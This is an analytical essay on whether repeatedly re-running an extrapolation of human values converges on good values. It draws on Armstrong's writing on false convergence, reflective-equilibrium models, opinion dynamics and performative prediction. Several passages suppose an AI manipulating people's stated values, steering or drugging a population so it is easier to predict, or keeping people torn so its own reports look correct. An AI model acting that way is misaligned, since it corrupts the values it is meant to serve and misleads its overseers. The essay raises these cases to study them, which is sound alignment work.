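Nobody has built an extrapolator for humanity. The closest existing schemes use public input to revise an AI's written values. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys two early efforts. In Collective Constitutional AI, which involved the developer Anthropic, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. A model trained on the results showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. OpenAI funded similar experiments, which ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and trouble combining views on polarising issues. The survey concludes that developers have explored such methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

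Changing opinions are the reason to consult people again, but they also make any single consultation hard to interpret. A survey taken just after a scandal may pick up a passing mood. Hibbard expected averaging over many people to filter out individual inconsistencies, but it would not filter out a mood they all shared. An AI that updated at every time step would act on that mood immediately.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document that has changed substantially since the first version in 2024, partly in response to public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had also run pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader consultation.

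OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller attempt, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

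The researchers then turned these disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read people's preferences and suggested revisions, and an automated system proposed revisions and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the public's. The researcher noticed some things the system missed, such as that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Reviewers at OpenAI then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

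Like Hibbard's acting agent, this process infers values from people's judgements of particular cases instead of asking them to write rules. But it used real people, and the model represented the document. Participants ranked replies to prompts rather than possible futures, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI says better methods would need to give participants more context and more time to deliberate, so the survey measured something closer to their decisions than their volitions. Unlike Hibbard's automatic update, the process also let staff reject what the public wanted.

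OpenAI called this a first iteration. A second would have the same problem as Goertzel's stopping rule. If agreement rose from 80% to 90%, the revisions might have brought the Model Spec closer to the public's views, or people might have grown used to models that followed it. Surveying people who had never used those models as well would help distinguish the two explanations, as long as they were otherwise similar to users.

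*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repeating process for AI models that a country develops for itself, with Denmark as the example. Citizens propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers decides on each proposal and challenge. The committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a record of who supported each and why. The committee reconsiders contested provisions at scheduled reviews and can replace the main wording with a minority one.

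A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it persists after informed deliberation, belongs to a group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values that evidence could not settle. The deliberation requirement brings the process a little closer to extrapolation than an ordinary opinion poll. The process also resembles Goertzel's series, because people study the current text before they revise it. A contested provision becomes settled again when the disagreement ends, but this is as ambiguous as agreement between two extrapolations. Good arguments might have persuaded the minority, or the minority might have spent ten years with an AI trained on the majority's wording. The written record would not show which had happened, but it would at least preserve the minority's old view, so that later citizens could take it up again.

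Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee members were developers, whom they assumed to be honest. Some citizens tried to insert harmful provisions. With up to 55% of citizens doing this, at least 90% of the constitution's provisions were harmless in at least 95% of runs. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats protected the constitution almost completely but left citizens with less power. The committee was also slow. Even when every citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, so a real constitution could fall behind the people it was supposed to follow.

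The simulation left out the feedback that matters most for re-extrapolation, in which an AI learns from the constitution and then changes the citizens who will next revise it. Each provision stayed harmful or harmless throughout, and honest committee members always judged it with the same accuracy. Beltoft and colleagues left repeated rounds of training to future work, so their results concern how well the process withstands sabotage by people, not influence from the AI.

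## The case against trusting an answer because it has settled

Goertzel's series of extrapolations and Yudkowsky's series of imaginary, slightly wiser selves both end when the answer stops changing. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks an answer's stability is weak evidence that it is good, because mistakes can also make an answer stop changing.

### How reflection can stop too early

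Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) starts with a person trying to make their moral views consistent. They compare their general principles with their reactions to particular cases, and decide what to change when the two conflict. They stop when they feel no urge to change anything else. At that point, they have judged their values only by those same values. Their original beliefs affected the changes they made but play no part in deciding when to stop.

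A CEV that had gone badly wrong would pass this test too. Armstrong points out that nobody would know anything about it except that it was coherent and called for no further extrapolation. *Attractors and Values*, a 1997 message by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, similarly defines a "convergence thesis" that the possible histories of civilisations tend to come together over time. The thesis leaves open what they come together on, so it could be true of a wonderful future or a dreadful one.

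Armstrong then considers the errors that any long process of reflection will contain, whether they come from faulty computation, confused concepts or the weakness of human brains. People keep revising their values while those values conflict, so a later step can undo an earlier mistake. But if a mistake makes their values consistent, they stop revising them. Random errors therefore don't simply cancel out, and they tend to end the process early. In a long process, small errors near the start can also lead to very different endpoints.

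Armstrong's example is someone who values both preserving human cultures and individual freedom. Suppose a language will die out unless children attend a school that teaches in it. This person has to decide whether parents may insist on the school, how old a child must be to refuse, and what to do if most children refuse. If this person stopped caring about cultures, these questions would become easy. Their values would also be more consistent, and none of their remaining values would give them a reason to start caring again. Armstrong thinks a value dropped in this way is unlikely to come back. He adds that people can also lose a value without any reasoning, by becoming so enamoured of a possible future that they forget their objections to it.

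The same thing could happen between runs. Suppose an AI's first answer gave slightly too little weight to preserving cultures, and several small languages died out as a result. Few people would be left to object by the second run, so it might well return the same answer.

A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* replied that self-consistency is a necessary condition, which many proposed goals for an AI fail to meet, and that nobody had proposed it as the whole aim. The commenter also noted that a fixed point can be found without repeating a process until it stops. An AI could instead list many consistent sets of values and compare them, much as Yudkowsky suggested surveying the possible endpoints of CEV. This avoids getting stuck in whichever one comes first, but the comparison requires some standard besides consistency, and Armstrong complains that the usual stopping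 test doesn't contain one.

### Values defined by where they stop

*Values determined by "stopping" properties* describes several ways people might stop changing. Lotus-eaters pursue pleasure until they reach a drowsy contentment they don't want to wake from. "Mindless outsourcers" are people whose minds run as software and who destroy their own identities under pressure to be efficient, so that nobody is left to want a change. An AI that defines people's values as whatever they say at the end of an interview might manipulate them into saying something convenient.

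Armstrong calls these stopping conditions *local*, meaning that they depend only on the state in which the process stops, not on where it began or how it got there. With a local condition, even mild pressure can carry values a very long way. He illustrates this with a game, slightly simplified here, in which two players each start by naming 100 euros. Both receive the lower of the two sums, and a player who named less than the other gets two euros extra. They take turns changing their numbers until neither wants to.

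If the players think only one move ahead, the first drops to 99 and stands to collect 101. The second now stands to collect only 99, so drops to 98 to collect 100. They keep undercutting each other, each move raising the payoff of the player who makes it, until one names 0 and the other names 1. Neither can gain by moving again, so one leaves with two euros and the other with nothing.

In a 2013 post about "Mahatma Armstrong", Armstrong imagines this happening to his own values. The first Armstrong wants to care more about other people. The second becomes a perfect altruist towards humans and starts to care more about animals. The third cares equally about all sentient creatures. The fourth worries that nobody can say exactly what sentience is, so he includes every living thing. Viruses blur the boundary of life, so the fifth decides to value everything worthwhile, such as art and beauty.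 The sixth finds beauty in everything. The seventh is distressed that animals keep eating each other and damaging valuable rocks, and concludes that he should destroy all life and preserve what remains in stasis.

Armstrong presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. An objector might say that the seventh Armstrong's values are really his, since he reached them by a path he wanted to follow. Armstrong replies that once he knows where the path goes, he should change it.

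Several readers thought the sequence was too silly to worry about. One, moridinamael, pointed out that "value everything worthwhile" is circular, and that a more intelligent Armstrong should notice this sooner than the original. Others found it hard to say where the sequence should have stopped. In one imaginary conversation, an AI asks a person which step was the first it should have forbidden. The person isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make them a little smarter. The AI agrees, and asks which ways of making people smarter are safe.

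A commenter on *Values determined by “stopping” properties* raised the more basic objection that people dislike the lotus-eaters' future because they don't want to become lotus-eaters. A future that swung between lotus-eating and mindless outsourcing would never settle, but it would be about as bad. This seems right, and it limits what Armstrong's argument can establish. Stability isn't a defect in itself, but it doesn't make up for a bad result. Armstrong replied that if an end state is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities.

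### Four kinds of remedy

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* lists four broad ways to prevent false convergence:

1. Reduce the errors in the extrapolation.
2. Solve most of the problem in advance, for example by specifying the correct values.
3. Stay close to the starting point.
4. Work out what bad endpoints have in common, and avoid those features.

Reducing errors helps, but it doesn't change the stopping test, so any remaining error can still become permanent. Yudkowsky doubted that programmers could specify the correct values in advance.

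A reader proposed a version of the fourth remedy, in which resolving an inconsistency must never make a person's morality simpler. Morality would then develop like a body of law. Armstrong had already suggested something similar, that an AI's values should be about as complex as human values. The rule would forbid solving the problem of culture and freedom by forgetting about culture. But another reader described a society with a separate set of moral rules for each race. A strict complexity rule would forbid replacing them with a single set for everybody, because that would make the society's morality simpler.

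Armstrong mostly relies on penalising an extrapolation for moving too far from present human values and on removing the AI's power to manipulate the process. Present human values are not precisely defined, but he thinks some values are clearly further from them than others. The values of an AI that cares only about making paperclips are very far away, and the values of an AI that cares only about making money are quite far. Like Yudkowsky, he doubts that forbidding particular kinds of influence would be enough. Terms such as "coercion" are hard to define, and a very capable AI might change someone's deepest values through relaxed conversation.

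He also suggests a way to measure distance. Let U and V be two sets of values, each of which scores possible worlds:

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U)

E_U(U) is the expected score of the world, measured by U, if an agent devoted to U were in charge. E_V(U) is the expected score, also measured by U, if an agent devoted to V were in charge instead. The distance from U to V is the first score minus the second. Suppose that, measured by people's present values, the world they would build scores 100 and the world their extrapolated values would produce scores 90. The distance from present to extrapolated values is then 10. The distance in the other direction could be 60, because it is measured on the extrapolated values' own scale.

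A penalty on distance could block moral progress, and Yudkowsky feared that a powerful Last Judge might do the same. One commenter on the 2013 post gave the example of a committed racist, who would never accept a version of themselves without the racism. As a compromise, the commenter proposed allowing only two or three steps of self-revision at first, then letting the result determine whether to permit more. That would have stopped the 2013 sequence before it reached viruses, but it would also stop a good sequence of the same length.

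Armstrong's *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* gives another reason to stay close to people's present values. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, yet if each designed an ideal universe, the others would probably hate it. He argues that the further an AI extrapolates people's values, the harder it becomes to find agreement. He would prefer to combine people's present wishes first and then extrapolate the result. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from a 2025 series, notes that people with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and autonomy, and that many of their disputes are really about facts, but it concludes that this supports only very limited kinds of convergence.

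### A process without an endpoint

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI safety, came closer to Hibbard's view in the 2015 discussion. If values are adaptations to people's surroundings, including their society and culture, they will keep changing as long as those surroundings do. People will want different things from limited resources, and society will keep reaching new compromises. Sotala suspected that people expected a final set of values because they were used to describing agents with utility functions, which assume fixed preferences. He suggested asking what the process of change should look like instead of what it should lead to.

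Another participant replied that such a process might have to keep events from changing faster, or more abruptly, than people's valuations of them. Each generation would then get roughly what it wanted while society gradually became something else. In a re-extrapolating system, this condition would limit how much the AI could change the world between one run and the next.

A limit on how fast values change would prevent some of the failures that worry Armstrong, such as an AI converting a population to a new outlook within a few years, but it would not prevent slow ones. Lotus-eaters might approve of every small step towards their final state, while getting what they wanted at each moment.

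The same discussion raised the possibility that values could spread for reasons unrelated to their merits. One commenter imagined two kinds of being, A and B, that differ only in that A reproduces slightly faster. Eventually almost everyone is an A, although nobody has died early or changed their mind. Armstrong suggested that even consistent values could be unstable when their holders deal with others, for example if a powerful being refused to trade with anyone who held a particular value. The process view therefore needs standards for deciding which of these pressures are acceptable.

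In 2018 Sotala also questioned whether distance was the right thing to fear. He values nature, literature, democracy and the human species, but would not mind if his descendants replaced them all with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and did not suffer much. Armstrong replied that Sotala valued those things for himself and not necessarily for everyone, so descendants without them would not be far from his values. Armstrong's formula gives the same result, because a change that involves no loss by Sotala's values adds nothing to the distance. The two disagree less than they first appear to, since both want to protect whatever people now care about protecting. To do that, an AI would have to know which of people's values those are.

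### What philosophers have found

Philosophers call this kind of reflection *reflective equilibrium*, a method John Rawls made famous in 1971. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight defines it as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in the light of relevant argument and theory. For example, someone who believes in maximising well-being may discover that their principle would allow something they find monstrous. They can then revise the principle or change their mind about the case.

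They also disagree about how much weight a person's first judgements should keep. Catherine Elgin starts with a presumption in their favour, because beliefs might fit together only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Armstrong's person who forgets about culture became consistent in this way. Michael DePaul, by contrast, allows for complete conversions, as when someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and adopts a new outlook.

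Beisbart, Betz and Brun turned the method into a formal model in 2021. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, explain how it works. An agent starts out committed to some sentences from a fixed stock. It looks for a theory that fits those commitments, adjusts the commitments to fit the theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes. Three scores guide it:

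- *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments.
- *Systematicity* compares the number of principles in the theory with the number of sentences it contains.
- *Faithfulness* measures how close the commitments have stayed to the original ones.

The designer gives each score a weight, and the weights add up to 1. As long as faithfulness has some weight, the stopping point depends directly on where the agent began, as Armstrong would like. If faithfulness had no weight, the model would have the kind of local stopping condition he distrusts.

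Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a different model to find out whether different people would reach the same equilibrium. Their agents consider cases one at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When a rule conflicts with an agent's intuition about a case, the agent can change the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision.

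Two careful people can correct the same definition in different ways. Suppose both think a typical sport has physical effort, competition and fixed rules but no audience, and they call something a sport if it differs from this in at most one way. A chess tournament with spectators has an audience and no physical effort, so their definition excludes it, but both feel sure that it is a sport. One person fixes this by dropping physical effort from the typical sport, and the other by adding an audience. Both definitions now include the tournament, but only the first includes a game of chess at home, and only the second includes ballet.

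In the model, such choices accumulate. When ten agents started with different rules, they ended in close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but the more intuitions the agents had, the more their equilibria differed, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. Even agents with the same rule, intuitions and order of cases did not always agree. They tended to agree only if they also had the same habits for resolving conflicts and the same view of which features mattered most. A common pattern in their intuitions mattered only when they had intuitions about roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer.

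Every agent in the model is guaranteed to settle, partly because agents can never reverse a judgement, so the model can't test Armstrong's claim that lost values seldom return. The agents also never talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that they would converge much faster if they did, especially if some were more influential than others. This matters for CEV because Yudkowsky's extrapolated people influence one another as they develop. If they all agreed because of one influential person, their agreement would be poor evidence that this person was right.

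There is some evidence that real people's conclusions depend on the path they take to reach them. Knight cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which found that the order and wording of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' judgements. Neither expertise nor time for reflection reduced the effect. Rawls had already accepted that the course of a person's reflection might affect what they concluded.

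The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should retrace their steps to find where they diverged, then ask whether either would now choose differently. If neither would, he is willing to call both conclusions justified. An AI could compare two extrapolations in the same way if it had kept a record of the steps.

### Progress or drift?

People have revised their values many times, and few would want to undo all those changes. Lukas Gloor, replying to the 2013 post, imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man is right about where the reasoning leads but wrong to count that as an objection. Gloor concluded that the first Armstrong should have no vote on the final values until he has gone through all the arguments. Gloor did think something had gone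 wrong by the seventh Armstrong, but his evidence was the reasoning at each step, not the strangeness of the conclusion.

*Are there multiple moral endpoints* makes a more personal case for progress. Its author feels wiser and kinder than before, expects to become more so through experience and argument, and can imagine where this might end. But lotus-eaters might look back on their anxious ancestors with the same satisfaction. They would find it harder to pass Gloor's test, which examines each step.

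Examining the steps does not always resolve the question. Participants in the 2015 discussion disagreed about why most Westerners no longer honour their ancestors. One thought people had let the value lapse because it was expensive and the dead could not complain. Another said people no longer believed they could have any relationship with the dead. A third pointed out that many Westerners say they believe in an afterlife but still do little for their ancestors. Armstrong thought a consistent person would keep the value and act on it less when it cost too much.

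These explanations would lead an extrapolator to different results. If people changed their beliefs, it should work out what they would do if they knew the truth about death. If they were only avoiding the expense, they still hold the value and might act on it again in a richer world. If the value itself has disappeared, an extrapolator that uses data only from living people may never find it.

A *moral realist*, who thinks there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinions, may welcome an endpoint that does not depend on the starting point, since people investigating the same facts should reach the same answer. Armstrong acknowledges this, but says that these processes have many endpoints. In the 2013 discussion, one commenter imagined ten trillion starting points leading to a thousand endpoints, and took this as a sign that the process was flawed. Another commenter, gjm, questioned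 this because most searches for a best answer have far fewer acceptable results than starting points. Having few endpoints is not a flaw, but if they conflict, something other than the moral facts has determined which one people reach.

Armstrong has another reply to realists, some of whom expect the true morality to horrify people today. He asks them either to show that the extrapolation's end point is good or to let him tie it to present values, since tying it should make little difference if they are right. But Gloor's eighteenth-century man could have made the same request to keep his prejudices.

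Even if reflection mixes progress with drift, the overall result could be an improvement. A society that abolished slavery but also forgot some good traditions of hospitality would still be better overall. Armstrong's argument shows how losses can occur and persist, but not that they outweigh the gains. It is hard to check whether they do, because people who have lost a value will tend to leave it out when they add up what their society has gained and lost.

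Keeping a record of earlier people would help show whether a value was lost by accident. Moridinamael suggested keeping the first Armstrong available throughout and requiring each new version to persuade him before the process continued. An AI that repeats the extrapolation could likewise store its models of the people it read at each run. If a later population no longer cared about preserving cultures, the AI could restart from the earlier population, present the arguments in different orders, and see how often the value disappeared. If the value usually survived, its loss was probably an accident.

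A comment on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposes a similar test for a heroin addict's craving. The test is whether the person, before they had the craving, would have wanted it removed, and whether they would be glad afterwards if it were gone. Applied to a whole population, the test would identify changes that both earlier and later people endorse. But it would also give weight again to earlier people's prejudices, and it could recover only values that people still held when the AI first read them.

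## When repeated runs settle, swing or run away

Goertzel would stop extrapolating once several answers in a row agree, while Hibbard doubts that updates would ever reach a final set of values. Whether a particular loop settles depends mostly on its gain, or how strongly each answer affects the next.

### A loop with one number

Suppose an AI keeps extrapolating a single quantity, the number of hours a week that people would want, on reflection, to spend in the company of machines. Let v(n) be the answer at run n, and suppose that living with one answer affects the next like this:

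v(n+1) = 10 + s v(n)

People who had spent no time with machines would want 10 hours. The gain, s, is positive if the company makes people want more of it, and negative if it makes them miss their friends. No real population is this simple, so the model is only an illustration. Starting from v(0) = 0, it gives:

| Gain s | Answers from the first run on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles towards 20 |
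| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | swings less each time, towards 6.67 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | swings for ever |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | adds 10 every run |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | runs away, by a larger step each time |

A fixed point v* has to satisfy v* = 10 + s v*, so v* = 10/(1 − s). Subtracting this from the equation for v(n+1) gives

v(n+1) − v* = s (v(n) − v*)

Each run therefore multiplies the distance from the fixed point by s. At s = 0.5 the distance halves. At s = −1 the fixed point is 5, and each answer is as far from it as the last one, but on the opposite side. At s = 1.2 the fixed point is −50, which is not a possible number of hours, and each run moves the answer 20% further from it. At s = 1 there is no fixed point.

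Nobody can spend more than 168 hours a week with machines. At s = 1.2, the answer would pass that limit on the ninth run. If the AI then capped its answer at 168, every later run would also return 168, and someone who looked only at the last few runs would see perfect agreement.

The earlier steps would have shown whether the answer was going to settle or run away. At s = 0.5 the answer rises by 10, then 5, then 2.5, and at s = 1.2 it rises by 10, then 12, then 14.4. Dividing one step by the step before it gives the gain. With real people the estimate would be rougher, because they also change for reasons unrelated to the AI.

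### When people change slowly

So far, people have adjusted fully to each answer before the next run. Suppose instead that they move only a fraction k of the way, either because values change slowly or because the AI acts gently:

v(n+1) = v(n) + k [10 + s v(n) − v(n)]

The fixed point doesn't move, but the gain becomes 1 − k(1 − s). With s = −1 and k = 0.5, the gain is zero, so the loop that swung between 10 and 0 forever now goes to 5 in one run and stays there. Stronger swings need smaller steps. At s = −3, k = 0.5 still leaves a permanent swing, but k = 0.25 removes it.

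When the loop would have settled anyway, slower adjustment delays it. At s = 0.5, the answer comes within one hour of its fixed point in 5 runs if people adjust fully, and in 11 if they adjust halfway each time.

Partial adjustment does not stop a runaway. When s is above 1, the new gain, 1 + k(s − 1), is also above 1 for every k greater than zero. With s = 1.2 and k = 0.5, each run takes the answer 10% further from the fixed point instead of 20%. Running the extrapolation twice as often, with half the adjustment each time, would make almost no difference, since two runs would multiply the distance by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, compared with 1.2 for one full run. Only k = 0 would stop the growth, and then people's values would not respond to anything.

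Limiting the speed of change, an idea from the 2015 discussion of Armstrong's essay, could stop a society from swinging back and forth between policies, but it would only delay runaway change.

### Two places to settle

The one-number model is a straight line, so it has at most one fixed point (except in the trivial case where every answer repeats itself). A curved response can have several. Researchers who study how opinions spread often use the Galam majority model, which *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) sets out. A population splits at random into groups of three, everyone adopts the majority view in their group, and then the groups reshuffle. If a share x of people hold a view, all three members of a group hold it with probability x³, and exactly two do with probability 3x²(1 − x). The share in the next round is the sum of these:

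x(n+1) = 3x² − 2x³

If 45% of people hold the view at the start, the share falls to 42.5%, 38.9%, 33.6%, 26.3%, 17.1%, 7.7% and 1.7% over the first seven rounds, and to below 0.1% in the eighth. If 55% hold it at the start, the share rises by the same amounts, and after eight rounds almost everyone holds the view.

The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. The gain at any point is the slope of the curve, 6x(1 − x). *Opinion Dynamics and Unifying Principles* (2022) gives its values at the fixed points as 0, 3/2 and 0. A small departure from an even split grows by half in each round, while a small departure from unanimity almost vanishes. So 0 and 1 are attractors, and ½ is a tipping point between them.

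*Sociophysics* (2008), a review of these models, applies the same equation to a hierarchy of elections in which groups of three choose a representative for the level above by majority vote. A party with 43% support at the bottom has 40% of the representatives one level up, then 35%, 28% and 20% at the next three levels.

Something similar could happen if an AI adapted each neighbourhood to whatever most of its residents would want on reflection. Two societies that began at 45% and 55% would end up unanimous in opposite directions, and both would pass Goertzel's test. Partial adjustment would not prevent this either, because the gain at the tipping point would be 1 + k/2, which is still above 1. CEV has some protection because it acts only where people's wishes agree, so it would not act on an evenly divided question. But people would still influence one another, and the AI could start to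 act once most of them had moved to one side.

Ties can move the tipping point away from one half. They occur in groups with an even number of members, and *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* notes that a shared prejudice about how to break them drastically upsets the balance. If groups have four members and every tie goes to the same side, a short calculation puts that side's tipping point at about 23%, so a view held by a quarter of people could take over. An AI's default settings might have the same effect as such a prejudice if people who could not agree kept the defaults.

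### A prediction that comes true after its announcement

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would act on a forecast and so change the outcome. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a public forecast of prices can be accurate, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year.

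Suppose a forecaster announces that a candidate will win a share p of the vote, and the candidate then wins a share F(p). If F is *continuous*, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the result jump, then at least one announcement p* satisfies F(p*) = p*, so that forecast comes true even though it has affected the vote.

Simon's argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, can be drawn on a square with the forecast along the bottom, the result up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The graph of F starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If F is continuous, its graph must touch the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of many quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

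The theorem applies only if the result stays within limits and changes continuously. The one-number model at s = 1 breaks the first condition, and its line, 10 + v, runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. An election can break the second condition. If a candidate's supporters all stay at home when a forecast gives the candidate at least half the vote, and all turn out when it gives less, then every forecast is wrong.

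Economists and philosophers disagree about how often real responses are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the theorem rarely applies because the assumption is so unlike social life. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

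### What this does for CEV's recursion problem

Yudkowsky's extrapolating AI has to predict what people will regret, and their regrets depend on what it decides. The theorem shows that a consistent choice can still exist despite this circularity. Suppose the AI is choosing how freely people may edit their own emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each level x, let F(x) be the level that people would later wish it had chosen, having lived with x. If F is continuous, there is at least one level where F(x) = x, meaning that people who had lived with that level would still want it.

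This is also why a plain choice between allowing and forbidding something is harder. With only two options there is no continuous scale, so people may regret whichever one the AI picks. In that case a compromise might work, such as allowing people to edit some emotions but not others. If several answers are consistent, the theorem gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

Even when a fixed point exists, repeated runs may not reach it. At s = −1 the one-number loop has a fixed point at 5 but jumps over it every time. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers proved that a correct prediction exists but did not show how to find one efficiently. Palacio-Vera (2023) adds in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster would need to know people's entire response to the forecast, including how far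 they believe it, and might never learn this.

Palacio-Vera also describes Kurt Rothschild's 1964 extension to farm prices. Farmers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, so a high price can lead to a glut and a low price to a shortage. If a public forecast is perfect and the market is stable, the price swings less and less until it settles. If the forecast is imperfect and people trust it at all, the price never reaches equilibrium.

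Palacio-Vera's own model has two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like savers who join a run on a bank. If hermits are a significant part of the group, a forecaster has a stable equilibrium to predict. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast comes true if people believe it. Goertzel's series would therefore be least trustworthy in a society of trackers.

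A single run of the extrapolation can search for a fixed point by calculation, but it must predict how people will respond to its answer. An AI that re-runs the extrapolation can observe their response instead, but its successive answers are not guaranteed to settle.

### Retraining a model on people it has changed

The most developed mathematics for such loops comes from machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, set out the theory of *performative prediction* in 2020. It covers models whose predictions change the data that developers later use to retrain them. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

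Let θ stand for the model's settings and z for one record, such as a borrower's details and whether they repaid. D(θ) is the distribution of records that people produce once the bank is using θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for a bad prediction. The bank retrains by choosing the settings with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θ(t))

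Three quantities determine whether retraining is sure to settle:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data move when the settings change. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The theory uses the "earth mover's" distance between distributions, which is the least work it would take to reshape one heap of earth into another.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the settings change.
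- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. In a steep-sided bowl, a push of a given strength moves the lowest point only a little.

If εβ/γ is below 1, the settings approach a single stable point, and after t rounds their distance from it is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the original distance. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the gap. The ratio is an upper limit on the size of the gain. The one-number model is a special case in which the loss is the squared error (z − θ)², so β and γ are both 2 and the ratio is the size of s.

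Retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold, but it does not have to, because the ratio describes the worst case. The majority model has a ratio of 1.5, from the slope at its tipping point. It still settles from every starting point, but not always in the same place.

The 2020 paper also reports a simulation of retraining in credit scoring, where loan applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to look more reliable. The scores settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

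### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model is the best one for the data that people produce while it is in use. Another model might do better on the different data that it would produce. The 2020 paper illustrates this with coins whose bias depends on the forecast. Take two equally large groups, with chances of some event that depend on θ:

chance = ½ ± (0.2 + 0.2θ)

forecast = ½ ± θ

At the stable setting, θ = 0.25, the forecasts are 75% for one group and 25% for the other, which exactly match the true rates. The setting with the lowest loss, θ = 1/3, gives forecasts of about 83% and 17%, while the true rates are about 77% and 23%. These forecasts are less accurate, but they push the groups' true rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

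Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, in which a model fits people as they are, from *steering*, in which it changes them to make them easier to predict. An AI that served people's values by steering would resemble the one in Hibbard's example that drugs a city's residents into loving it. So in a loop that extrapolates values, the "best" point in this theory may be worse for people than the stable one, because the loss measures only how well the answers fit people after the answers have changed them.

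Weak influence keeps the two points close together. According to the 2020 paper, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the settings. With stronger influence, they can be as far apart as possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case whose only stable point has the highest loss of any point. If ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the ratio is still below 1, and retraining reliably leads to that point.

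Perdomo gives an example in which an accurate forecast is worthless. Whatever chance the forecaster announces, the true chance ends up one percentage point closer to 50%. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above it is right on average, but the event becomes a coin toss and the forecast explains nothing. Announcing 0% or 100% would be wrong by one point but would make the event almost perfectly predictable. Similarly, an AI could report that people are evenly torn over some question, keep them evenly torn by acting on the report, and get the same result on the next run, which would make the first report look correct.

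### When people remember earlier answers

In the basic theory, people's behaviour depends only on the model now in use. But values also depend on earlier answers, since someone who grew up under one answer and grew old under another carries the effects of both. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) allows for such lasting effects by letting the next population depend on the current one as well as on the model, as this report's response function R does.

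Memory can help repeated runs settle. In one of their examples, a population keeps a fraction 1 − δ of its old distribution and takes a fraction δ from its response to the new model. This is the partial adjustment described above, with δ in place of k.

The old population's effect on the next one can also stop retraining from settling. In another example, the population is a single number d, the model's prediction is θ, and the next state is 1 + εd + εθ. Retraining sets θ equal to the current d, so the two effects add up to a gain of 2ε. At ε = 0.6 the gain is 1.2 and the loop runs away, although the basic theory predicts that it settles for any ε below 1. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining settles if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits the effect of both the old population and the new model.

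Their definition of settling is also stricter. It requires a *stable pair*, which is a population and a model where the population stops changing while the model is in use, and the model is the best one for that population. This is the right test for re-extrapolation because a repeated answer alone does not pass it.

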